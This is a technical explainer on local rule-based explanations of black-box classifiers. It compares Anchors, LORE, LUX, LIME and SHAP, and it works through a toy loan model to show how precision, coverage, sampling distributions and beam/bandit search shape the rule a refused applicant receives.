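# Explaining a Single AI Decision with Rules: Methods, Limits and Use

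## What it means to explain one decision with a rule

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. One type of explanation it produces is the local rule explanation, a short if-then statement that accounts for a single decision, such as "the model refused this loan because there is no guarantor and debt is high". The reader may be an applicant who wants to know why the loan was refused, a developer looking for the cause of an error, or a regulator.

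In this field, a model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a decision. A case is a single input, such as one loan application, and its features are its recorded properties, such as income or age. Programmers can write such a function by hand, but a machine-learning algorithm derives it from past examples, and the result may contain millions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

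People call such a model a black box, though the phrase covers two different situations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that a company keeps secret. The remedies differ. A lender could publish a secret formula tomorrow, but publishing every weight of a large neural network would tell a refused customer nothing. Many explanation methods get around both obstacles in the same way, by submitting inputs and watching which decisions come back. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, assume that the investigator can query the black box as often as necessary, which they think realistic in court or when a company stress-tests its own product. (An applicant at home with one refusal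 letter has no such access.)

### The loan model

A model small enough to check by hand makes the terms concrete. It reads four yes/no features of a loan application, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- I: sufficient income
- D: low debt
- J: a steady job
- G: a guarantor, someone who undertakes to repay if the borrower does not

The model approves a loan if (I and D) or (J and G). An applicant can therefore qualify through their own finances or through a job plus someone else's promise. This applicant has a steady job and nothing else: I=0, D=0 (meaning debt is high), J=1, G=0. Neither condition is met, so the model refuses. It approves 7 of the 16 possible combinations of the four features and refuses 9.

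A real lender's model would have many more features, and nobody outside the bank would see its formula. Here the formula is given, so anyone can check a proposed explanation against it.

### Local or global, added afterwards or readable by design

The formula is a global explanation of the loan model because it gives the decision for every possible application. It implies that the model refuses whenever at least one of I and D is 0 and at least one of J and G is 0. This can be written as four rules: refuse if I=0 and J=0, if I=0 and G=0, if D=0 and J=0, or if D=0 and G=0. A local explanation only has to account for the decision on this applicant, who has a steady job. The rules with J=0 therefore don't apply, and either of the other two is enough to explain the refusal. For example, "Debt is high and there is no guarantor, so the model refuses" correctly explains this refusal, but it doesn't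 explain when the model approves a loan.

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) use the same measure for local and global explanations: how often the model gives the same decision to two cases that agree on a chosen set of features. One of the two cases is the applicant in the local version and a random case in the global version, so the global figure is the average of the local ones. For the guarantor feature alone, with all 16 combinations of feature values equally likely, the local figure for the applicant is 0.75. The global figure is about 0.58, only slightly above the 0.51 for two applications compared at random. The missing guarantor therefore explains much of this refusal, even though the guarantor feature by itself explains very little about the model.

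Explanations also differ in where they come from. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, distinguish models that are explainable by design, whose reasons anyone can read directly, from black boxes to which someone adds an explanation afterwards ("post hoc" in the literature). "Local" and "post hoc" describe different properties, though they are easy to confuse because the best-known methods are both. A small decision tree, for example, is explainable by design, and the whole tree is a global explanation while the branch that one applicant follows is a local one. A researcher can also add a global explanation to a black box afterwards by training a readable model, called a surrogate, to imitate it.

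Rudin objects to explaining black boxes afterwards when the stakes are high, and would have people build readable models instead. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation, one that reflects exactly what the model does, would equal the model, so nobody would need the model any more. Explanations of black boxes must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. This seems right for surrogates that stand in for a whole model, but it does not apply to a single rule. In the loan model, "Debt is high and there is no guarantor, so the model refuses" holds without exception, even though it covers only a quarter of the possible applications. Rudin's worry still matters in practice, because the reader of a rule about a real black box usually cannot tell whether the rule has exceptions.

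Rudin also argues that a rule can match a model's outputs without matching how the model works. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, but that rule would misdescribe what the model computes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces a more general problem to the definition of faithfulness, which leaves open what exactly an explanation claims about the model. Common measures are based on different answers, so they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

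Explaining decisions with rules predates black-box machine learning. In the 1970s, MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, ran on rules that its builders had collected from experts. A doctor could type WHY to find out why the program was asking a question. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. In response to WHY, the program printed its rule 37 in English, showing which conditions were already established and which one was still open. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. These explanations were faithful because the program ran on the rules it printed. Neural networks had no rules to print, so in the 1990s researchers tried to extract some. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*,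 queried a trained network with artificial cases and built a decision tree from its outputs. On four datasets, the trees matched their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. These were global explanations, meaning that each tree described a whole network rather than one decision. Explanations of single decisions became popular with LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), and SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which both attach numbers to features. Methods that produce local rules followed in 2018. The method in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for a short rule that almost always holds, while LORE, by Guidotti and colleagues, reads a rule from a small decision tree fitted near the case.

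### Rules, attributions and counterfactuals

A rule pairs a decision with one or more conditions that must all hold. Conditions on numeric features are ranges. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old with no job and no car who is refused a loan of 10,000. The rule for the refusal is "if the applicant is at most 25 and has no job, and the amount is above 5,000, then deny."

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the decision. To get these numbers LIME makes altered copies of the case, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model in which copies close to the original count for more. Formally, it picks from a class of simple models the g that minimises

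L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the model f, π determines how much each copy counts according to its closeness to the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The user sees a short list of features with weights. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model diagnoses flu, and the list has sneezing and headache counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

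SHAP's output looks similar, but its numbers have to add up. They lead from the model's average output, φ₀, to its output on this case:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

Each φ is the average change in the expected output from learning one feature, across all possible orders of learning the M features. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee prove that it is the only additive attribution with three properties they consider desirable, including that the numbers sum to the output and that a feature's φ never falls when its contribution to the model grows.

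If an approval counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0, and all combinations are equally likely, the loan model's average output is 7/16, or about 0.44. Learning first that the applicant has no guarantor lowers the expected output from 0.44 to 0.25, while learning this last lowers it from 0.5 to 0. Averaged over all 24 orders, the change is −0.35 for the missing guarantor, −0.10 each for income and debt, and +0.11 for the steady job. These changes sum to −0.44, which takes the output from its average down to 0.

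The +0.11 is odd, though, because a steady job makes no difference to this model for anyone without a guarantor. The credit comes from the orders in which the job is revealed before the lack of a guarantor. This follows correctly from SHAP's definition, but an applicant who reads that the job "counted in your favour" will probably draw the wrong conclusion. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution rests on hidden choices of this sort, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite an experiment with six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

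A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Everything else stays the same, and ideally the change is as small as possible. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender refused someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved them at £45,000. For the loan applicant, the smallest change is adding a guarantor, but a sufficient income together with low debt would also lead to approval. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals in many situations, because the smallest change may not be feasible (an applicant may know nobody willing to guarantee a loan).

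Unlike a list of weights, a rule states the range of cases in which it is valid. Ribeiro and colleagues argue this in the Anchors paper, using a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies that weight to a review containing "not good" will predict the model's verdict wrongly, and the list of weights gives no sign of the mistake. The corresponding rule is that if "not" and "bad" both occur, the model's verdict is favourable. When either word is missing, the reader can see that the rule does not apply. Similarly, in the loan model, the weight of −0.35 for a missing guarantor does not show that people with a sufficient income and low debt get their loan without one, whereas a rule with the conditions D=0 and G=0 clearly does not apply to those people. However, a rule gives no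 information beyond its conditions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that a single anchor does not usefully narrow down what the model is when the model could be an arbitrarily deep decision tree.

### Precision, coverage and length

Two numbers describe how good a rule is. Let x be the case, f the model, A the rule's conditions, and z a case drawn at random from some probability distribution. Then, with the definitions from the Anchors paper,

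precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A )

coverage(A) = P( z meets A )

A rule's precision is how often the model gives the rule's decision when a case meets its conditions. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet those conditions. Since the 16 combinations are equally likely, we can find both by counting. Eight combinations have G=0, and the model refuses all of them except the two with sufficient income and low debt. The rule "if G=0, refuse" therefore has a precision of 6/8 and a coverage of 8/16. The table lists this rule and some others that fit the applicant.

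| Conditions for "refuse" | Combinations that meet them | Refusals among these | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 9 | 0.56 | 1 |
| G=0 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| D=0 and J=1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D=0 and G=0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| I=0, D=0 and G=0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.125 |
| I=0, D=0, J=1 and G=0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 |

Ideally, a rule is short, precise and widely applicable, but no rule in the table is all three. Adding a condition to a rule never increases its coverage and doesn't always raise its precision. For example, D=0 alone has a precision of 0.75, but adding J=1 lowers it to 0.5, because a steady job makes the other route to a loan possible. The rule at the bottom of the table is perfectly precise, but it explains nothing because it only describes the applicant.

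A rule's length matters because people have to hold its conditions in their heads. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research that puts the limit at four or five interacting variables, and note that rules which guarantee the decision are often too large to be practical. Without that guarantee, rules can be shorter. The Anchors method sets a precision threshold (0.95 in the experiments) and favors the rules with the widest coverage among those that meet it. It looks for short rules because they tend to cover more. In the loan model, a threshold of 0.95 gives either D=0 and G=0 or I=0 and G=0. The two rules do equally well, so whether the applicant hears about debt or income depends on how the method breaks the tie. With a threshold of 0.7, "no guarantor" would be enough, so whoever sets the threshold influences the reason the applicant receives.

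Rules for the same model also vary in how long they need to be. Ribeiro and colleagues generated anchors for a model of 400 decision trees that predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will turn out badly. For one loan, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict "bad". For another, the rule for "good" needed both a credit score between 649 and 699 and a loan size between $5,400 and $10,000. Cases near the boundary between two decisions may need even longer rules.

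All these figures depend on the distribution from which z is drawn. The rule with D=0 and G=0 has no exceptions among the 16 combinations, so its precision stays at 1 however common or rare each combination is. The precision of the "no guarantor" rule, 0.75 here, can change with the distribution. It falls below 0.5 if most people who apply without a guarantor have a sufficient income and low debt.

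## Choosing the nearby cases on which the model is tested

To explain why a black-box model refused one application, a method submits other applications with a different income, debt, job or guarantor. Each method generates these test cases in its own way, which implies a sampling distribution, even if unstated. A rule's precision is a frequency among the sampled cases, so generating them differently can produce a different rule for the same applicant.

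### Four recipes

LIME makes its altered copies at random, and the nearer ones count for more. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, write the weight of a copy z of the case x as

w(z) = exp( −‖z − x‖² / σ² )

The kernel width, σ, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37. With σ = 0.25, the same copy has a weight of about one ten-millionth and is effectively ignored. Whoever chooses σ therefore decides which copies count as "near".

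To test a rule, Anchors holds the features in the rule's conditions fixed and redraws the others, regardless of how far the resulting cases are from the one being explained. For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues draw the other features together from a row of a validation dataset, which contains real cases that the model did not train on. To test "no guarantor", for example, the method keeps G=0 and takes income, debt and job from the same applicant. This preserves correlations between those features. Suppose half of all applicants have a sufficient income, half have low debt, and 40% have both. Drawing the two features together preserves the 40%, while drawing them separately would produce both in only 25% of cases.

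For LORE, Guidotti and colleagues wanted cases that are close to the original and lie on both sides of the decision boundary, where the model's decision changes. They breed such cases with a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of the applicant, swaps feature values between pairs of copies, replaces some values with random draws, and keeps the copies with the highest scores. After ten rounds it stops. One run looks for cases with the same decision and another for cases with the opposite decision. In the second run the score is

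score(z) = [1 if the decision differs] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x]

where d is a distance between 0 and 1. Take d to be the share of features that differ. For the loan applicant, adding a guarantor then scores 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and gaining both a sufficient income and low debt scores 1.5. Losing the job scores only 0.75 because the model still refuses. The two runs together aim for equal numbers of approvals and refusals, however rare approvals are among real applicants. That helps to locate the boundary, but a percentage counted in such a set describes no real population.

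The method in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (Bobek and Nalepa, 2024) starts from real cases instead. It takes the nearest cases with each decision, adds cases from around the boundary, and then adds any dense cluster of data that overlaps with these. LUX also adds some artificial cases where the model's prediction is uncertain or where a case is among neighbours with the opposite decision, although Bobek and Nalepa write in the abstract that it does not generate data. Like LORE, LUX then fits a decision tree to the collected cases.

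### One rule, several precisions

In the loan model, the rule "if G=0, refuse" fails only for applicants who have both a sufficient income and low debt. If those two features are independent of having a guarantor, then

precision(G=0) = 1 − P(I=1 and D=1)

With all 16 combinations equally likely, a quarter of the sampled applicants have both, which gives the 0.75 from before. Other samples give other figures:

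| Sampled applicants with both I and D | Precision of "if G=0, refuse" | Meets a threshold of 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | yes, just |
| 25% | 0.75 | no |
| 40% | 0.60 | no |

The model is the same in every row. A method with a threshold of 0.95 could give "no guarantor" as the full explanation if it sampled from the first population, but would have to add high debt or insufficient income if it sampled from either of the others. An applicant who hears only about the guarantor cannot know that the bank drew its test cases from people who mostly have weak finances.

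A more extreme sample can produce a rule with no conditions, which explains nothing. Suppose 2% of the sampled applicants have a sufficient income and low debt, and 2%, independently, have a job and a guarantor. The model then refuses 96% of the applicants, so the empty rule passes the threshold. Alibi, a software library that implements the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, can return such rules, and its documentation describes them as typical of very imbalanced datasets.

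### Combinations that do not occur

The calculation above assumed that income and debt are independent of having a guarantor, which is unlikely because people with strong finances seldom need one. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 25 have both a sufficient income and low debt. Twenty of these 25 have no guarantor, and neither do 20 of the other 75. The model approves 20 of the 40 real applicants without a guarantor, so the rule has a precision of 0.5. But a method that fixes G=0 and copies the other features from any of the 100 applicants estimates the precision as 0.75.

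Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.5 describes the people who actually apply without a guarantor, so it is the useful number for predicting what will happen to the next such applicant. The 0.75 describes what would happen if everyone lost their guarantor. It is arguably better for isolating the guarantor's effect within the model, provided that the combinations it relies on make sense. Sarpong and Commey draw the same distinction for feature attributions and note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

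The nearby cases that a method generates often don't resemble real ones. For example, one of the datasets in the Anchors paper describes people by sex, marital status and family relationship, among other things. A method that fixes "husband" and redraws the other features without regard to it can produce a husband who has never married. A model can behave differently on artificial cases than on real ones, which makes explanations built on them misleading.

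It is a little unclear how far Anchors suffers from this problem. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, say that it treats features as independent, and they blame this for its longest rules. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the features that the rule doesn't fix are drawn together from a single row. These features are then consistent with each other, though they may still clash with the fixed ones.

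Artificial cases also produce "phantom branches", which are branches of an explanation tree that no case in the test data follows. Bobek and Nalepa counted them on synthetic datasets with 2 to 15 features. Phantom branches made up 6% to 18% of LORE's trees, with the highest share at 15 features. For LUX the share was 4% with two features and 1% or 2% with more. A phantom branch can still yield a counterfactual, so an applicant could be advised to aim for a combination of features that no one in the data has.

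### Words and image patches

Text and images don't come as a table of features whose values can be redrawn, so methods split the input into pieces that people can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and treat the presence of each piece as a feature. To remove a piece, they have to replace it with something else.

In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues replace a word with another of the same part of speech and favour words with similar meanings. The altered sentences are grammatical but can be very strange. One of their models answered "dog" when asked which animal a photograph features. It also answered "dog" to the altered question "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" The anchor was the single word "What". This test exposes a fault, since a sensible model should not answer "dog" to a question about toenails, but it reveals little about how the model treats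 questions that people ask.

Alibi's documentation lists two alternatives. One replaces words with a placeholder for an unknown word, which takes less computation but loses more of the context. The other has a language model fill the gaps. The model can fill them all in one pass, choosing each new word independently of the others, or one at a time, so that each new word can fit the previous ones. Filling them one at a time takes much more computation. Users can save time by generating many samples from a few gapped sentences, but the samples are then less varied.

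To change a patch of an image, one can paint it in its average colour or lay another picture over it. Ribeiro and colleagues used other pictures to test a model that recognises dog breeds. They kept the patches in the rule and covered the rest with other photographs, which produced beagles underwater, in the sky and with human bodies. The model still classified these as beagles with over 90% confidence. Ribeiro and colleagues call the images bizarre and think the images give some insight into the model, but they warn against using the explanations to compare images. They list realistic perturbations as an open problem for all methods of this type.

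### Cut-points from bins

Numeric features cause a separate difficulty for Anchors because they must be divided into bins before it starts. Alibi cuts each feature at quantiles, for example into four groups with equal numbers of people, so the model has no influence on where the cuts fall.

Suppose a sufficient income means £30,000 or more, and the nearest cut-points are £24,000 and £36,000. An applicant with low debt, a steady job and no guarantor earns £28,000, and the model refuses the loan because that income is below £30,000. No rule can use that threshold because it is not a cut-point. The closest available condition is an income between £24,000 and £36,000. If incomes are evenly spread within that bin, half of those who match this applicant on every binned feature get a loan, so even the longest rule has a precision of 0.5.

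Without bins, Anchors can always fall back on a rule that matches the case exactly. With bins, as the example shows, even the most specific rule may not be precise enough. According to Alibi's documentation, the precision threshold is sometimes unreachable for this reason, and the software then returns the best rule it found. A user who doesn't check the reported precision could mistake this rule for an ordinary anchor. Cut-points in published rules can also mislead. The credit scores of 649 and 699 in the Lending Club anchors are probably the edges of bins, so the model's prediction need not change at those values. LORE avoids the problem by using a decision tree to choose the cut-points.

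### Too wide or too narrow

When the case being explained lies far from the boundary, a narrow neighbourhood tends to contain only cases that get the same decision. A simple model fitted to such a sample can reproduce every decision in it and still place the boundary almost anywhere. Khadka and colleagues also cite experiments in which a small σ made LIME less stable because so few copies kept much weight. A wider neighbourhood includes both decisions, but it also includes parts of the boundary that are irrelevant to the applicant.

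Khadka and colleagues' method, ABLE, searches for the model's decision boundary near the case. It adds a little noise to the case, changes each noisy copy just enough to flip the decision, and then changes the result back until the decision flips again. This gives pairs of points that closely bracket the boundary, and ABLE fits a linear model to them. Its output is a set of weights, but the sampling problem is the same as for rules. In a comparison with LIME and three of its descendants over 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, ABLE imitated the network most accurately in 16 and was the most stable in 12. The comparison included four variants of ABLE, which raised the chance that one of them would come first. ABLE also needs the model's predicted probabilities, which a lender that only returns "approve" or "refuse" does not supply.

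There may be no width at which an explanation is both accurate and practical to check. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports an earlier negative result by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, who found that typical local explanations are accurate only in extremely small regions. These regions can shrink exponentially with the number of features. Checking such an explanation then takes a huge number of samples, because hardly any of them fall in the region.

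### Different rules from one run to the next

Since most of these methods draw cases at random, running one twice on the same applicant can give different reasons. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times on each case and compared the features in the resulting rules using the Jaccard coefficient. This is the number of features two rules share divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means identical sets. When the black box was a neural network, LORE scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on three datasets and Anchors between 0.53 and 0.79. When it was a support vector machine, another common type of classifier, LORE scored between 0.71 and 0.87 and Anchors between 0.32 and 0.70.

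Bobek and Nalepa applied the same measure to synthetic datasets with 4 to 18 features and got a different ranking. Anchors averaged 0.85 over their 15 datasets, LUX 0.79 and LORE 0.75. Anchors beat LUX on 11 of the 15, although they write that LUX performed best. LUX scored as low as 0.42, even though they describe its selection of cases as deterministic. Using mostly real data evidently does not guarantee a repeatable explanation.

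Amoukou and Brunel counted whole rules instead of comparing features. They took 100 cases from each of three datasets, made 50 slightly noisy versions of every case, and counted the different rules each method produced per case. Anchors produced an average of 10 on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants and their risk of reoffending, 7 on a health survey and 14 on a dataset about employees leaving their jobs. Their own method produced between 1 and 2 on each. When they ran Anchors 50 times on the same COMPAS case without noise, it still produced 7 different rules on average. Most of the variation on COMPAS therefore seems to come from the randomness in Anchors itself.

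Each of the three papers concludes that its own method is the most stable, and the first two disagree about how LORE and Anchors compare. The rankings therefore deserve little weight, though the instability itself is well supported. Fixing the random seed would make the output repeatable, but the reason given to the applicant would then depend on an arbitrary seed.

### Remedies and what they cost

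One remedy is conditional sampling, which draws values for the remaining features only from cases that resemble the applicant on the fixed features. In the example of 100 applicants, this gives the probability of 0.5. Amoukou and Brunel estimate such probabilities with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. For a chosen set of features, they send the case down each tree and follow both branches wherever the tree splits on a feature outside the set. Training cases that end up in the same leaves form the comparison group. On COMPAS, the resulting rules covered 30% of unseen cases and matched the model's decision on 95% of those, compared with 23% and 92% for Anchors. On the employee data, the two methods were equally accurate. The black boxes in this comparison were also random forests, which probably helped Amoukou and Brunel's method.

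The estimates are hard to get right when there are many features. To keep the search manageable, Amoukou and Brunel consider only the ten features that the forest uses most. Conditional sampling can also make a feature seem relevant when the model doesn't use it. If hardly any tenants had a sufficient income and low debt, or a job and a guarantor, the rule "rents a home, so refused" would have high precision even if the model had no information about housing.

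Generative models learn what real cases look like and produce similar new ones. Khadka and colleagues describe a variant of LIME that compresses each case with a neural network, alters the compressed version and expands it again. Another variant preserves causal relationships between features, which it infers from a reference dataset. Both should produce fewer contradictory cases, such as never-married husbands, but they need data that an outside investigator may not have. They also add a second model whose mistakes can end up in the explanation.

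The simplest way to avoid impossible cases is to stay close to real ones. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025), a study of frost prediction, does this to test whether explanations are robust. It groups the real data into clusters of about ten, builds neighbours from the clusters' most central members, and discards any neighbour for which the model's prediction changes. Discarding these neighbours suits a robustness test, but it would invalidate a measurement of precision, because they are the cases where the rule fails.

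Real cases are also scarce near an unusual applicant. Guidotti and colleagues tried fitting their trees to the 100 nearest real cases, and these trees matched the black box with a score of 0.86, compared with 0.99 for trees fitted to the genetic algorithm's cases. The gap overstates the advantage of artificial data, because they scored each tree on the same cases it was fitted to. Scarcity still makes a rule hard to verify. If a rule has a true precision of 0.95 and 20 past applicants meet its conditions, there is a 36% chance that the model refused all 20 and the rule looks perfect. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 applicants, and a bank may not have 59 who resemble this one.

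## Searching for a short rule that almost always holds

A method that generates artificial cases can make thousands to test a rule on. The harder problem is the number of possible rules. Any selection of the applicant's feature values can serve as a rule's conditions, so four features give 16 rules and 60 yes/no features give more than a billion billion. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) notes that finding the most precise rule of a given length is NP-hard even when the model is a single decision tree, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

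Anchors tests only a small share of the possible rules and estimates their precision from samples. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still describe it as a widely used baseline.

### What the search looks for

Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor as a rule whose conditions the case itself meets and whose precision is at least a threshold τ. Nobody can compute a rule's exact precision for an arbitrary black box, so they only require the search to be confident that the precision is high enough. Among the rules that pass, they want the one with the widest coverage:

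maximise coverage(A), subject to P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With τ at 0.95 as before, they set the error probability δ to 0.05. The threshold τ limits the share of exceptions a rule may have, so a rule with a true precision of 0.96 qualifies even though it fails for 4% of the cases it covers. The error probability δ limits the risk that a lucky sample lets through a rule below the threshold, such as one with a true precision of 0.90.

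### Adding one condition at a time

The search starts from the empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds conditions that are true of the case. In the first round, the candidate conditions are the refused loan applicant's four feature values. With all 16 combinations equally likely, "no guarantor", "high debt" and "insufficient income" each have a precision of 0.75, and "steady job" has 0.375. Anchors has to estimate these figures by querying the model on sampled cases.

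It then keeps the best few candidates, a technique known as beam search. Ribeiro and colleagues keep ten, but two are enough here. This eliminates the steady job and one of the three tied candidates. In the second round, Anchors extends both kept candidates with each of the remaining conditions. Whichever two it kept, the new candidates include "no guarantor and insufficient income" and "no guarantor and high debt", which both have a precision of 1.

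A candidate counts as an anchor once the lower end of its confidence interval is above the threshold. The simplest version of the search stops there. The beam search continues looking for an anchor with wider coverage, and it discards any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor so far, since adding conditions can only narrow a rule. Both anchors here cover 0.25 of the combinations and no three-condition rule covers more than 0.125, so the search ends after two rounds with the same tie between income and debt. Coverage is also an estimate, based on 10,000 samples by default according to Alibi's documentation, so a chance difference in the third decimal place can break the tie.

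Keeping several candidates protects against an unlucky first choice. Suppose the model approves a loan for another applicant, who has a sufficient income, low debt and a steady job but no guarantor. Each of the three strengths alone has a precision of 0.625 for approval. A search that keeps one candidate might pick the steady job. Adding the best second condition raises the precision to only 0.75, so the search adds a third and ends with "sufficient income, low debt and a steady job". This rule has no exceptions, but the job is irrelevant to the approval. A search that keeps two candidates always retains income or debt after the first round, so it finds "sufficient income and low debt", which has twice the coverage. A wider beam makes such mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out, because conditions that matter only in combination can look useless one at a time.

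### Deciding which candidate to test next

With 60 features and a beam of ten, five rounds produce up to 2,360 candidate rules. Testing each one 1,000 times would take over two million queries, many of them on rules that already looked hopeless after a few dozen.

Choosing which candidate rule to test with the next query is a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates and must choose which arm to pull next. Each candidate rule is a machine, and its precision is the payout rate. Each query is a pull, and it wins if the model gives the same decision as in the original case. The goal is to identify the best machines, not to maximize winnings along the way. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) defines the task as finding the best m arms with an error probability of at most δ,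 in as few pulls as possible.

Anchors uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013). It maintains a confidence interval for the precision of each candidate. If the model's decision matched in a share p of n queries, the interval contains every value q for which

n · d(p, q) ≤ β

where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

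The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the name. It measures how badly a true precision of q fits an observed share of p. A smaller δ makes β larger, so demanding more certainty widens the intervals.

When the search keeps one candidate, each step queries the leader, which has the best average so far, and the rival whose interval has the highest upper bound. The comparison ends when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.1. For a beam of ten, the algorithm compares the ten leaders with the rest in the same way.

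Suppose that β is 3 and that two of the loan applicant's candidates have had 100 queries each. "No guarantor" matched 75 times, so its interval begins at about 0.64. "Steady job" matched 38 times, so its interval ends at about 0.50, and there is no reason to query it again. The three candidates tied at 0.75 are harder, because no amount of sampling can establish an order that doesn't exist. Without the tolerance, the algorithm would go on querying them. (It would also use far more queries than the 16 it takes to try every possible application, so this kind of search only pays off for larger models.)

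*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the method, used Hoeffding bounds to compare candidates. The width of these bounds doesn't depend on the observed share, whereas KL intervals become much narrower near 1, where the final check against the threshold takes place. If every query matches and β is 3, the KL lower bound passes 0.95 after 59 queries and the Hoeffding bound after about 600. The example of the bank's past applicants also gave 59, because the calculation is the same. In practice β is larger, since the algorithm makes many comparisons and any of them could be wrong.

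### What the guarantee covers

Anchors aims to return a rule whose precision is at least τ, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the random samples used to estimate precision. A lender that explains 10,000 refusals with δ at 0.05 should expect that up to 500 of the rules may fall short of the threshold, and it won't be able to tell which ones. Even a rule that meets the threshold may have exceptions, and the next applicant may be one. Alibi returns examples of generated cases where the rule fails, and a lender that shows rules to people would do well to look at them.

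The rule is not guaranteed to be the shortest possible or to have the widest possible coverage. KL-LUCB ensures only that the candidates kept in each round are probably within ε of the best available in that round. Choosing good candidates in every round can still miss the best rule, as the approved applicant's superfluous job condition showed. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) criticises Anchors for guaranteeing neither correctness nor minimality, and favours deriving rules by logic.

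The guarantee also holds only for the sampling distribution. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured the effect of this limit in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They trained small neural networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, which can be translated into logical formulas. For each anchor, a program then estimated what share of all feature combinations meeting its conditions get the stated decision. The anchors' reported precision averaged about 0.99 on each of three datasets. The estimates differed from the reported figures by an average of 0.13 for Lending Club loans, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.34 for income. When the researchers counted only combinations that differed from the case in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps fell to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

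Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' precision estimates can be unrealistically high. That seems slightly unfair, because their count weights every combination equally, while Anchors draws its cases from data. But a user who sees "precision 0.99" next to a rule will probably read it as a property of the model, and these results show how wrong that can be. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) found that most heuristic explanations of boosted trees are inadequate when judged over all possible inputs. This test is stricter than the one Anchors is designed to meet, since its precision threshold permits exceptions.

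### How the rules performed in 2018, and where they conflict

Ribeiro and colleagues generated anchors for three datasets and three types of model, then applied each rule to unseen test cases. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. Average coverage ranged from 28.6% for a logistic regression on the loan data down to 1.1% for a neural network on the reoffending data, so a typical rule for that network applied to about one person in 90. For comparison, they simulated a user who applies LIME's weights to every new case, and this user was right 66% to 81% of the time. They also simulated a user who predicts only when LIME's weights give a clear enough answer, with the cut-off tuned to match the precision of Anchors. This user covered more cases than Anchors in five of the nine combinations and fewer in four. The advantage of anchors was therefore their clear limits, not wider coverage.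 (Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on people too.)

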